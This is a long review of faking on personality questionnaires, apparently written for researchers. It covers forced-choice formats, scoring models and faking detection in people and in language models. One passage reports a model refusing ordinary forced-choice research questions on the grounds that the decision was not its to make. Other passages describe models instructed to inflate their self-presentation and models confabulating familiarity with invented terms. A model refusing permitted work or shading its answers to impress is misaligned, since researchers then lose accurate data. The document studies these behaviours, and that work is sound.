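The motive to fake may also differ in strength. Cao and Drasgow combined real and simulated high-stakes situations. Few employers give applicants the same test in two formats, so the studies available to Speer and colleagues probably relied more on instructed faking, which tends to produce larger effects.

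So 0.06 may be a correct average for the studies that Cao and Drasgow collected, but 0.61 gives employers a better idea of how much motivated people can raise the score that matters for a job, though many real applicants will fake less.

### Does the type of forced choice matter?

Martínez and Salgado collected 82 samples and concluded that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking best. In studies where the same people answered honestly and then faked, they found that faking inflated conscientiousness scores by 0.49 on quasi-ipsative tests and 1.27 on ipsative ones, after correcting for measurement error. In studies with other designs, scores were inflated less on ipsative tests than on quasi-ipsative ones.

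| Inflation in conscientiousness (corrected d) | Ipsative | Quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, honest and faking | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| Separate groups, honest and faking | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Job applicants | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The 1.27 is also based on only 366 people in six samples. Because the result reverses among applicants, the 0.49 and 1.27 can't support a general preference for quasi-ipsative tests. The reversal doesn't prove that ipsative tests are better either, since the samples differed in their tests, jobs and comparison groups. A stronger reason to prefer quasi-ipsative tests is that their scores allow at least some comparison between people.

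Martínez and Salgado also conclude that faking has little practical effect when real applicants take forced-choice tests. Their figures support this for most traits but not for conscientiousness. Before correction, applicants' inflation in conscientiousness was 0.35 on quasi-ipsative tests, compared with 0.37 on rating tests (the average of two earlier meta-analyses). For emotional stability, the figures were 0.05 and 0.34. Forced choice may therefore reduce faking much more on traits where applicants are willing to accept a lower score than on conscientiousness, which nearly every employer wants.

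Forced choice also failed to reduce faking in a study of socially aversive traits, such as those in the Dark Triad. In *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, Valone and Meade (2024) followed recommended practice to build a forced-choice test and a rating test of these traits. When participants answered as an ideal job applicant would, their scores changed as much on the forced-choice test as on the rating test.

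One possible reason is that statements about faults are hard to match for desirability. Raters might give similar scores to "I enjoy flattering people to get my way" and "I enjoy watching people fail", but an applicant for a sales job would see that admitting to flattery would hurt their chances less. Whatever the reason, the benefits found for the Big Five may not extend to tests meant to screen out manipulative or callous people.

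### Faked blocks as a separate process

An average rise in scores doesn't reveal which blocks failed. Frick's mixture model, which treats each answer as either honest or faked, can estimate this. The honest answers follow the Thurstonian model. The faked ones depend only on which order of statements looks best, so they carry no information about the person's traits. The probability that a person fakes a particular block is

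P(fake) = Φ(θ + α)

where θ is the person's general tendency to fake and α is how easy the block is to fake.

Frick calculates α from the agreement among fakers. There are six ways to rank three statements. If fakers choose all six equally often, each has a probability of 1/6 and no ranking looks better than another. The more unequal the probabilities are, the easier the block is to fake:

S = sum of (probability of each ranking − 1/6)², and α = Φ⁻¹(S)

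The second step only converts S to the same scale as θ. For a person with θ = 0, the probability of faking the block is S.

| What fakers do with the block | S | Probability of faking if θ = 0 | Probability of faking if θ = 2.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose equally among four rankings | 0.08 | 8% | 94% |
| Choose equally between two rankings | 0.33 | 33% | 99% |
| All choose the same ranking | 0.83 | 83% | Over 99% |

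The value of 2.97 is the average tendency Frick found when she applied the model to 1,244 people. They had answered a Big Five questionnaire with 20 blocks of three statements, first honestly and then as if they were applying for a Master's programme in psychology, with instructions that listed the traits the university wanted. About half of the participants took a version with well-matched blocks. For the others, the test developers had replaced one statement in each of seven blocks with a more desirable one.

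All seven altered blocks were easier to fake than the originals, so matching had helped, but it hadn't made any block safe from faking. Even for the block hardest to fake, the model implies that a person with an average tendency to fake had about an 83 per cent probability of faking it. Participants also agreed on preferences that didn't show up in the desirability ratings. In one block, fakers put "I like to talk to strangers" first, and in another they put "I love big parties" last. Both statements describe an extravert, but the students who rated them had judged their general appeal, not how they would look to a psychology department. Statements can also seem more or less attractive depending on which other statements appear next to them.

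Frick therefore recommends matching statements by their ratings and then testing the finished blocks. A developer can replace a statement that fakers always put first, or drop the block.

The model isn't designed to correct an applicant's score. Estimating it requires the same people to answer under both low and high stakes, and an employer normally has only the high-stakes answers. Participants' faking tendencies also varied so little that Frick considers the individual estimates unreliable. And if the model is right, someone who fakes 10 of 20 blocks gives the employer honest information in only the other 10.

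### What forced choice protects, and what it costs

The clearest benefit of forced choice, which has little to do with faking, is that respondents can't agree with everything, choose the middle option throughout or give every statement a 5. The format would also have blocked the strategy that spread among the retailer's employees, who answered only with 1s and 5s.

It is less certain whether forced choice makes tests predict better when people fake. Speer and colleagues found that forced-choice and rating formats had similar criterion validity overall, but that forced choice did better in faking contexts. Huber and colleagues found no such advantage. When people answered honestly, scores on all three of their tests had an average correlation of 0.15 with outside measures, such as grades and self-reported conduct at work. When people faked, the average was 0.15 for the ratings, 0.14 for the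 strictly matched forced-choice test and 0.09 for the loosely matched one. Each group had only about 100 people, too few to detect differences of this size reliably.

The ratings seem to have kept their validity by measuring something other than the intended traits. Participants' honest and faked ratings of the same trait correlated at only 0.32 on average. Faking also made ratings of different traits correlate more strongly with each other, and a single general factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in faked ratings, compared with 36 per cent in honest ones. When Huber and colleagues removed this factor, the validity of the faked ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.01. The factor may reflect how well people understand what a good employee would say. That could help an employer predict performance, but it wouldn't show whether an applicant is organised or kind.

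Forced choice usually costs some precision, because choosing one statement over another conveys less than rating each on a five-point scale. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average reliability of honest scores was between 0.69 and 0.73 on the forced-choice versions and 0.84 on the ratings. They suggest adding a few well-matched blocks to make up the difference. A standard formula for the effect of test length suggests that it would take more than a few. To raise reliability from 0.71 to 0.84, the test would have to be longer by a factor of

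(0.84 × 0.29) / (0.71 × 0.16) = 2.1

or about 43 blocks instead of 20. The real loss may be smaller, though. Habits such as agreeing with everything are consistent, so they can make ratings look more reliable than they are. When Li and colleagues corrected for three of these habits, the reliability of the ratings fell to 0.70.

Developers also have more work to do, because they need desirability ratings for the job in question, enough respondents to estimate the scoring model, and ideally a faking study to find the weak blocks. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment reacted similarly to all four versions, so careful matching doesn't seem to annoy people more than careless matching. Another drawback is that forced choice may give clever applicants an advantage.

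## Do forced-choice questionnaires work on language models?

A forced-choice questionnaire with well-matched statements largely stops a language model from raising its scores on every trait at once. It protects much less against faking when the model knows which trait to favour. GPT-4, for example, used a job description to fake a forced-choice test better than most students did. A model may also choose a statement because of its position in the prompt, which can make a questionnaire look harder to fake than it is.

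### Fifty characters and thirty pairs

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* is the most direct test. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji built a forced-choice questionnaire for models, starting with 100 Big Five statements that have been public since the 1990s and setting aside two about voting. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated how desirable each statement is for an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9, 30 times. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.99. To check the models against human opinion, the researchers also had both rate 100 trait adjectives, and these ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

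A computer then chose 30 pairs from the remaining 98 statements, keeping the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible. The largest difference was 0.18 points, and the average was 0.03. The two statements in each pair measure different traits. For example, "Get chores done right away" is paired with "Make friends easily", and both were rated 8.07.

Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answered as 50 invented characters. For each character, the researchers drew five trait scores at random, following the correlations between traits found in people, and turned them into sentences of adjectives qualified by words such as "very" or "a bit". Each model played every character under two instructions, one to be honest and one to give a really good impression. Under each instruction, it rated the 60 statements one by one and also judged the 30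 pairs, for a total of 1,800 questionnaires across all models.

The language model compared the two statements in each pair on a graded scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate), where 4 meant they were about the same. Okada and colleagues then estimated trait scores with a Thurstonian model.

On the rating scales, the instruction to impress moved scores on all five traits in the favourable direction in all nine models. Most models' average shift across traits was larger than 0.5. With the forced-choice pairs, the shifts were typically below 0.5 and often close to zero, though some models still shifted noticeably. The shifts tended to shrink most in the models that shifted most on the ratings. More capable models were not consistently better or worse.

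Ratings often recovered the characters' intended trait scores better than the pairs did, but for most models the scores from the pairs still had a correlation of at least 0.50 with the intended scores. The pairs may have done worse partly because they gave only 30 choices, compared with 60 ratings. If the correlation for the pairs were 0.60 and random error were the only problem, doubling the number of pairs would raise it to about 0.73.

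### Is the shift as large as in people?

Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on rating scales as comparable to those of people told to fake, citing the meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues. They also warn that the human studies used many different tests. The effect sizes may not be comparable either, because Okada and colleagues divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, not of the scores as in an ordinary d. If honest and faked scores have the same spread and correlate at r, then

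paired d = ordinary d / √(2 × (1 − r))

The table shows what the 0.75 that Speer and colleagues found on rating tests becomes at different correlations.

| Correlation between honest and faked scores | Ordinary d | Paired d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.68 |

Huber and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between people's honest and faked ratings. A model playing the same character twice could be far more consistent, because the character's description stays in the prompt. If its scores correlated at 0.90, a paired d of 1.68 would mean that it had faked only as much as the average person. But the instruction to impress could override the description and make all the characters answer alike, which would lower the correlation. Researchers need to report the ordinary d as well to compare models with people.

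The same problem affects the comparison between formats. Suppose the instruction raises scores by an ordinary d of 0.40 on both formats. If honest and faked scores correlate at 0.90 on the ratings and 0.60 on the pairs, the paired d is 0.89 for the ratings and 0.45 for the pairs. The forced-choice test would seem to halve the faking, even though scores rose equally on both. A shorter test has more random error, so its correlation may well be lower. But a difference in correlations can't explain the shifts near zero, because a shift of zero stays zero whatever it is divided by.

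### A rise that the pairs can't show

The choice of pairs may explain more. Okada and colleagues required 40 to 60 per cent of the pairs to have mixed keying, which helps to measure a person's overall level. The final questionnaire has 12 mixed pairs out of 30, but all 12 involve neuroticism, the one trait whose low end is attractive. If neuroticism is reversed into emotional stability, each of the 30 pairs combines either two virtues or two faults.

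Such pairs mostly measure differences between traits, like the pair with equal loadings that couldn't distinguish Anna from Ben. A model told to look better on every trait can therefore hardly raise its scores, but a character who really was better on every trait would hardly score higher either.

The recovery figures don't settle whether the pairs measure overall level. Suppose a test measured only how each trait compares with the character's own average, but did so perfectly. With emotional stability in place of neuroticism, the traits that Okada and colleagues gave their characters have an average correlation of 0.31. The test's scores would then correlate with the intended ones at

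√(1 − (1 + 4 × 0.31) / 5) = 0.74

So a test could reach a correlation of 0.70 even if it couldn't distinguish a character high on all five traits from one low on all five.

A shift of zero can also hide distorted profiles, because it is an average over 50 characters. Suppose half the characters are more agreeable than conscientious and the other half are the reverse. If a model told to impress answers "about the same" whenever an item pairs the two traits, the first half lose some agreeableness and the second half gain some. The average stays the same, but the test no longer distinguishes the two groups. Okada and colleagues plot recovery figures only for the honest instruction. Correlating the intended scores with those from the instruction to impress would show whether the test still recovers the characters' profiles when the model fakes.

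### What models say about themselves in each format

Using characters made recovery measurable but didn't show how the format affects a model's description of itself. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025; not the Li who compared four versions of a forced-choice test) asked six models how well 120 public statements matched their nature as an AI. The models rated each statement on a seven-point scale and also ranked the statements in blocks of three, within which desirability differed by at most two points on a ten-point scale. The researchers grouped the statements into blocks in five different ways and showed each block in all six possible orders.

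Both formats gave broadly similar results, with high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and low scores for neuroticism and extraversion. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal in the ratings, but most models ranked conscientiousness clearly higher. Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences better. However, rankings exaggerate small differences. A model that would rate one statement 6.5 and another 6.4 may rank the first higher every time, which makes the gap look as wide as one between 7 and 1.

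Forced choice also didn't always increase the differences between models. GPT-3.5 stood out from the other five in the ratings but resembled them in the rankings. The researchers scored the rankings with simple points, which makes comparisons between language models less trustworthy than Thurstonian scoring would. They also suggest that the lower extraversion scores from forced choice are closer to what the models are really like, since models have no need for social activities such as parties. They didn't compare the scores with the models' behaviour, so this is only a guess.

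Li and colleagues also calculated a consistency index for each format.

| Model | Ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The two columns measure different things, so forced choice may not be more reliable for the five of six models where it looks that way. The index for ratings compares a model's scores on ordinary and reversed statements. Llama's 0.33 means the two sets of scores differed by 4.7 points on average, out of a possible 6. A model would produce that gap by rating every statement about 6.3, or every statement about 1.7, whether or not the statement was reversed.

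The forced-choice index measures how often a model prefers the same statement when the order changes. A model that ranked statements at random would score about 0.66, because chance alone usually puts one of two statements ahead slightly more often than the other. GLM's 0.78 is closer to chance than to perfect consistency. Forced choice removes the habit that probably spoiled Llama's ratings, since no model can rank all three statements first. But the index doesn't measure whether the resulting scores are more accurate.

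Li and colleagues then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, while Llama and GLM became less consistent above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models kept roughly the same order of traits. The researchers say that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature, but they varied temperature only for the rankings, so they had no results from another format to compare.

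Four of the models took the forced-choice test in six languages. Average consistency ranged from 0.88 in Arabic to 0.90 in Spanish. Trait scores varied most across languages in GPT-3.5 and least in GPT-4o. Newer models' rankings seem fairly robust to translation, but their ratings might be too. Nobody told the models to fake, so the study can't show whether forced choice prevents faking.

### When position decides the answer

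Li and colleagues showed each block in six orders, and their results also reveal how much the order matters. They set the temperature to zero for this comparison, which left little randomness in the answers. Still, about 8 per cent of GPT-4o's comparisons went against its own majority preference, as did about 22 per cent of GLM's.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a similarly small effect of item order in a model that compared pairs of items for political science studies. Swapping the two items changed the winner in 8.5 to 8.8 per cent of pairs, while repeating a request unchanged gave a different winner 1.4 per cent of the time. Scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.98. The model chose the second item more often in one study but had almost no overall preference for either position in the other, so a fixed correction for position would not have worked.

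Other models' choices depend much more on the order of the options. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), models that judged which of two replies was better favoured the first one on every criterion and in every language tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position bias concentrated in choices between options of nearly equal value to the model. A good forced-choice test matches statements for desirability, which creates such choices for a model that favours desirable answers, so position bias may be worst in the pairs these tests use.

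The usual remedy for position bias is to show each option first in half of the attempts. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, explain why this can mislead. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labelled A and B, and asked each model for a single letter 40 times per dilemma, swapping the labels for half of the attempts. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Since B stood for each option 20 times, each option got 50 per cent of the choices, as it would from a model with no preference.

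Won and colleagues call this "position lock" and count a dilemma as locked if the letter the model chooses most often stays the same after the swap. A model with no preference would look locked on about 34 per cent of dilemmas by chance. The three models that had seemed least committed to either option were the most locked. The result depended on how the researchers accessed the model.

| Share of dilemmas locked | Usual client program | Direct developer access | Reasoning enabled |
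|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | – | 22% |

Sonnet's 50 per cent is not clearly above chance, but the other two are. Enabling reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Even at the highest setting, Opus reasoned on only 18 per cent of the prompts.

A locked model that always answered "left is moderately more accurate" would look immune to faking, because if the researcher assigned the sides at random, the instruction to impress would change nothing on average. Okada and colleagues assigned the sides at random, but their recovery figures rule out a complete lock in most of the models, because a model that ignored the statements couldn't have recovered the characters' traits. A partial lock could still have reduced both the shift and the recovery. Researchers could detect one by showing every pair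 in both orders under each instruction.

### Models that won't choose

In a study by Won and colleagues, Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 74 of the 720 requests made through direct developer access. It wrote that answering with one letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make. The other three Claude models never refused. When the researchers added instructions of the kind given to AI agents, Opus stopped refusing, but its choices on the dilemmas also changed, so the instructions affected more than its compliance with the format.

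Personality items can cause similar trouble because statements such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training, according to Li and colleagues. When a model gave an invalid answer, such as ranking all the statements equally, the researchers asked again until it gave a valid ranking. They acknowledge that this may make the answers less authentic. If a model declines nine times and ranks the statements on the tenth, the data include only the ranking and omit its usual response, which was to decline.

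The graded format lets a model avoid choosing by answering "about the same". But the order of the options may affect whether a model abstains. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options in a multiple-choice test of social bias. In 7.8 per cent of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining solely because the options had moved. The overall rate of abstaining barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at that rate would have missed the switches. Researchers should therefore report refusals and middle answers separately for each order.

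### Aiming for one trait

Forced choice makes it hard for a model to approve of every statement, which is roughly what Okada and colleagues asked the models to do when they told them to make a good impression. Their prompt named no job, and GPT-5 and Gemini had rated how desirable the statements were for an adult in general. In that situation, a model has little reason to describe itself as tidy rather than sociable.

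A job description gives a model a reason to favour some traits over others. Twelve of the 30 pairs contain a statement about conscientiousness, seven describing the high end and five the low end. A model can make itself look conscientious by favouring the seven and rejecting the five, though this lowers its scores on other traits. Matching the statements in each pair doesn't hide which ones measure conscientiousness, and most models can identify the trait a statement measures even if they haven't memorised the statement.

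This may be why GPT-4 did so well on a forced-choice test while the shifts in the nine newer models were often close to zero. The studies also used different tests and measured faking differently. A researcher could check this explanation by giving the models these 30 pairs along with job descriptions that call for different traits. If conscientiousness rose for a bookkeeping job and extraversion rose for a sales job, the average shift across all five traits might still be near zero for both jobs.

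### The missing experiment

People told to fake still raise their scores by about 0.41 on forced-choice tests, according to Speer and colleagues. Many language models shift less, which could mean that the format works better on models, or only that this questionnaire leaves less room for a general rise. Okada and colleagues call for a study that gives people and language models the same test and uses the same scoring model for both.

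Such a study would give people and models the 60 ratings and the 30 pairs under three instructions: answer honestly, make a good impression, and answer as if applying for a named job. Some of the people would answer honestly twice, to separate the effects of faking from those of practice. The models would answer both as characters and as themselves, and would see each pair in both orders. To equalise length, the researchers could compare the 30 pairs with 30 of the ratings. They would report each shift as an ordinary d for each trait in both groups.

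If people told to make a good impression also barely changed their scores on these pairs, the questionnaire would be the likely explanation. If people's scores rose by 0.4 while the models' scores barely changed, the explanation would be a difference between people and models, and the researchers could then check whether position lock or middle answers caused it. The job condition matters most for practical use, because an employer or a developer rarely wants a respondent who is merely good at everything.

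## Can faking be detected or deterred?

Psychologists can often tell that a group of applicants has faked, but they have no reliable way to tell which applicants did it. Researchers have been looking for a reliable method for more than 100 years, and every method so far misclassifies some people, as Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023) note in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring...* Warnings reduce faking moderately on average, but less in recruitment, where employers need them most. The remarks below about language models are mostly inferences from how models work, not experimental findings.

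### How often is a flag right?

A faking index is a number calculated from some feature of a person's answers, and the employer flags everyone who scores above a cut-off. The hit rate is the share of fakers who are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest applicants who are flagged. To know how likely a flagged applicant is to have faked, the employer also needs the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who fake.

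Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants fake, and an index catches 70 per cent of fakers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest applicants. It flags 210 fakers and 140 honest people, so the share of flags that are right is

210 / (210 + 140) = 0.60

Four in ten accusations would be false. If only 20 per cent of applicants faked, 47 per cent of the same index's accusations would be correct, and if 40 per cent faked, 70 per cent would be. This range is realistic because *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a review that puts the share of fakers at roughly 30 per cent, give or take 10 points.

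An employer who rejected everyone flagged would reduce the share of fakers among the remaining applicants from 30 to 14 per cent, but would also reject a fifth of the honest applicants. For 90 per cent of flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3 per cent. Raising the cut-off lowers the false-alarm rate but also lets more fakers through.

Nobody knows the base rate of faking among language models. If no model fakes unless told to, every uninstructed model that an index flags is a false positive, however accurate the index is. Researchers can measure an index's error rates by telling a model to fake in half of its runs, because they then know which runs should be flagged. But those rates apply to instructed faking, and a model that faked without being told to might show a different pattern of answers.

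### Virtues that may be real

Respondents score points on an impression management scale by claiming, for example, that they never swear or that they avoid listening to private conversations. Few people can truthfully make many such claims, so psychologists long took a high score as a sign of faking.

However, some people really do behave as well as they claim. In *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig studied 1,106 students and friends, relatives or partners who knew them well. The students' impression management scores correlated at 0.45 with the ratings these people gave them. We would expect a much weaker correlation if the students had made up their good behavior.

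*Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* found a strong association between participants' impression management scores and other people's reports of how aggressive they were. The participants answered anonymously and had no obvious reason to distort their answers. *Impression management in daily life* interprets the scores as reflecting self-control in dealing with others. *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* calls the possibility that high scorers are the honest ones "simple but troubling".

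Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. People told to make a good impression do raise their impression management scores. In hiring, a high score can therefore mean either virtue or faking, which is a problem for employers who use the scale to correct other scores.

For example, suppose Dora is careful and considerate, answers honestly, and scores 45 on conscientiousness and 12 on impression management. Emil gets the same two scores by lying. Farid also answers honestly and scores 42 and 4. If the employer subtracts half a point of conscientiousness for every point of impression management, Dora and Emil both fall to 39 and Farid to 40. Farid now ranks above Dora, who is more conscientious, and the employer still can't tell Dora from Emil.

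The correction can also make the test worse at predicting job performance. In the earlier example, removing a perfect measure of faking raised the correlation between conscientiousness and performance only from 0.20 to 0.22. Suppose instead that impression management scores partly reflect real self-control and correlate at 0.15 with performance. Removing everything that conscientiousness shares with them then gives

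(0.20 − 0.43 × 0.15) / √(1 − 0.43²) = 0.15

In practice, the effect is probably smaller in either direction, because Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss found an average correlation of only 0.01 between social desirability scores and performance. This helps explain why corrections haven't restored validity. Even a perfect faking scale would help little, and correcting with a real one also removes some of the trait.

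Röhner, Thoss and Uziel also tested whether people who score high on impression management fake differently from those who score low. They used data from 260 people who had answered an extraversion questionnaire honestly and then faked it. With two machine-learning methods, they tried to predict each person's impression management score from how their answers changed. The predictions mostly failed, which suggests that high and low scorers fake in much the same way. The exception was one method, which had some success when people faked high extraversion. Most applicants fake in that direction, so the result doesn't rule out a difference in hiring.

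Many of the claims on these scales are literally true of a language model. A model has never driven too fast or kept a library book, and its developer may have trained it not to swear, so it could get a high score by answering accurately. Another model might give low ratings because it treats the statements as not applicable, and a researcher could mistake the low ratings for candour.

Researchers could write new items that deny faults common in language models, such as "I have never given a user a false answer". Models do sometimes give false answers, so a model that agreed would be claiming too much, but it might do so because it lacks information about its own mistakes. A model that disagreed might only be repeating the standard disclaimer, learned in post-training, that AI systems can make mistakes.

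### Claiming to know things that don't exist

An overclaiming questionnaire asks respondents whether they know various things, some real, such as historical figures or scientific terms, and some invented. The hit rate (H) is the share of real things a respondent claims to know, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of invented things they claim to know. Both describe one person's answers, unlike the rates for a faking index, which describe how well the index classifies many people.

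Suppose someone claims to know 40 of 50 real things and 8 of 20 invented ones, so H is 0.8 and F is 0.4. A simple scoring method gives

accuracy = H − F = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

bias = (H + F) / 2 = (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

Accuracy measures how well the person distinguishes real things from invented ones, and bias measures how readily they claim to know either kind. Someone else with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 has the same accuracy of 0.4, but a bias of only 0.4. Both people know about the same amount, but the first says "yes" more readily.

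Psychologists often use signal detection theory instead, which first converts each rate to a position on the bell curve. A rate of 0.8 becomes 0.84 and a rate of 0.4 becomes −0.25. Then

accuracy = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09

bias = −(0.84 + (−0.25)) / 2 = −0.29

On this scale, zero means no bias and a negative value means a tendency to say "yes". The second person has the same accuracy of 1.09 and a bias of +0.29.

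People who claim to know an invented thing may be trying to impress, or they may have made an honest mistake, especially if the name resembles a real one. The evidence is mixed on which is more common. Paulhus and colleagues (2003) found that people who overclaimed more also scored higher on measures of self-enhancement such as narcissism. Goecke and colleagues (2020) found that overclaiming was largely unrelated to self-enhancement and to the ability to fake. Müller and Moshagen (2019) suggest that overclaiming may be an automatic process that has little to do with deliberately making a good impression.

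In a language model, a false alarm may be confabulation, which is plausible but false content produced without any aim to deceive. A model that has learned what scientific terms look like may rate an invented one as familiar and even define it. A researcher could test for a motive by comparing a neutral prompt with a job application. If the model rates 40 per cent of the invented terms as familiar in both, confabulation is enough to explain the result. If the share rises from 10 per cent in the neutral prompt to 40 per cent in the job application, self-presentation becomes more plausible, though the model may also be playing an applicant who exaggerates.

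The bias formula can also mislead when applied to models, because they know so much. A model that claims to know 99 per cent of the real terms and 40 per cent of the invented ones has a bias of about 0.70 by the simple method, compared with 0.60 for the person in the example. Both claimed the same share of invented terms, so the model's score is higher only because it claimed to know more real ones, which it probably did. For models, the false-alarm rate alone is easier to interpret. Researchers also need to invent new terms, because a model may have learned which terms in a published questionnaire are fake.

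### Separating honest answers from faked ones

Researchers can use statistical models to look for faking in the answers to personality questions, without adding trick questions. In *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) treated faking as an additional trait and estimated it from the answers of 3,046 job applicants. They also had people rate how desirable each answer would look to the employer, because the extreme answer isn't always the most desirable.

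Take the invented statement "I start every conversation", with the options disagree (0), partly agree (1) and agree (2). Raters might give these options desirability scores of 0, 2 and 1, because an applicant who talks to everyone all the time could seem tiring. In a simplified version of the model, the strength of each option is

strength = trait level × option number + faking level × desirability

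The probability of choosing an option is e^strength divided by the sum of e^strength over all three options. The table shows these probabilities for an extravert whose trait level and faking level are both 1.

| How the person answers | Disagree | Partly agree | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly (trait only) | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Editing an honest answer (trait and faking) | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Purely faking (faking only) | 9% | 67% | 24% |

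In earlier research, people thought aloud while taking a test. Some considered only what they were like, some considered only what an ideal applicant would say, and others considered both. In *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser (2025) therefore assumed that each applicant uses one of these three strategies throughout the test. They fitted a model based on this assumption to data from people in Germany applying for bank apprenticeships, police traineeships or jobs as insurance agents.

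| Applicants for | Honest | Editing | Purely faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank apprenticeships (3,046) | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| Police traineeships (1,824) | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Insurance jobs (2,007) | 27% | 57% | 16% |

In simulations with several strategies present, the model put 97 to 98 per cent of respondents in the right group. But the researchers had generated the simulated answers with the same model, so this shows only that the method works if its assumptions are true. Its accuracy on real applicants is unknown because nobody knows which of them faked.

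A better test used 306 people who had taken the same questionnaire for career counselling, where faking would only get them worse advice. The model classified 81 per cent of them as honest. If all of them were honest, its false-alarm rate was 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent in the base-rate example. Some may have flattered themselves anyway, which would make the rate lower.

The model also classifies more applicants as faking than other methods do. It put 56 to 73 per cent of applicants in the two faking groups, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the review that Seitz and Ulitzsch cite. This could be because the editing group includes people who only slightly improved their answers, whom other methods might count as honest.

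The results for the police applicants depend on details of the model. Seitz and Ulitzsch analysed the same 1,824 people with a very similar model that left out their scores on integrity, achievement motivation and intelligence. It classified 4 per cent of them as purely faking, compared with 9 per cent under the model that included those scores. The margins of error for the two estimates don't overlap, so they understate how uncertain the estimates are.

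Applicants with higher intelligence and integrity scores were more likely to be in the honest group. They may have had less need to fake. But an intelligent applicant might fake so consistently that the model classifies them as honest. The model could also miss fakers who have an unusual idea of what the employer wants. People disagree about what is desirable (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026, *When perceptions of social desirability differ*).

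These methods need hundreds or thousands of respondents with different trait levels. A thousand runs of one language model would not provide this because the runs differ mostly by chance. Running many models with many personas would provide more variety, but the statistical model might then separate well-played personas from badly played ones and label the badly played ones as fakers.

### Fast answers and slow answers

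Computerised tests can record how long a person takes over each statement, but studies have found both slower and faster responses when people fake. Faking might slow people down because lying takes extra thought, or speed them up because they skip the step of examining themselves.

Seitz and Ulitzsch offer an explanation, using a version of the three-strategy model that lets applicants switch strategy from one statement to the next and uses response times to help identify the strategy. For the police applicants, the median time was 5.9 seconds for honest answers, 6.5 seconds for edited ones and 4.7 seconds for purely faked ones. Editing takes longest because the applicant first finds an honest answer and then improves it. However, the model required edited answers to be slower than honest ones on average, after allowing for differences between people and statements, so that part of the result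 was built in. It did not constrain whether purely faked answers were slower or faster.

The times overlap a lot, since answers of the same type typically differed from the median for that type by 2 to 3 seconds. A rule that flagged every answer under 5 seconds would catch just over half of the purely faked answers, but would also flag many honest ones and miss most of the edited ones.

People also read at different speeds, so Fine and Pirak (2016), in *Faking Fast and Slow*, compared each person's times on the questions of interest with their own times on control questions in the same test. If two applicants both take 7 seconds on a question about honesty, but one usually takes 9 seconds and the other 4, the first has sped up and the second has slowed down.

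Single answers were difficult to classify even with response times. In simulations, Seitz and Ulitzsch's model identified the right strategy for 63 per cent of answers with response times and 59 per cent without them. Seitz and Ulitzsch recommend looking for general patterns in a person's answers, or in different people's answers to a statement, instead of relying on individual classifications.

According to the model, about half of the police applicants' answers were honest, a quarter were edited and a quarter were purely faked. About a third of the applicants (614) answered honestly throughout, and only 17 faked every answer. The other 1,193 switched strategies at least once. This supports the account in Brown and Böckenholt's *Intermittent Faking in High-Stakes Assessments*, which describes intermittent faking as a mixture of "real" and "ideal" answers. Frick's model applies this idea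 to forced-choice tests. The results also mean that applicants often can't be simply classified as fakers or non-fakers.

### What could replace hesitation in a model?

Response time doesn't measure hesitation in a language model as it does in people. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and producing the token "5" takes about the same amount of computation whether the answer is accurate or flattering. The delay depends mainly on the hardware, how busy the service is and how many tokens the model writes. A model that reasons before answering may write more about a difficult statement, but the extra length could also come from ambiguous wording or from developer settings that encourage long reasoning.

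The probabilities a model gives to the possible answers seem more promising for detecting faking. One model might rate "I thank the bus driver" 5 with a probability of 0.98, while another splits its probability between 3 and 5. The split looks like hesitation between an honest and a flattering answer, but it could also arise because the statement is hard to apply to a language model, which doesn't take buses.

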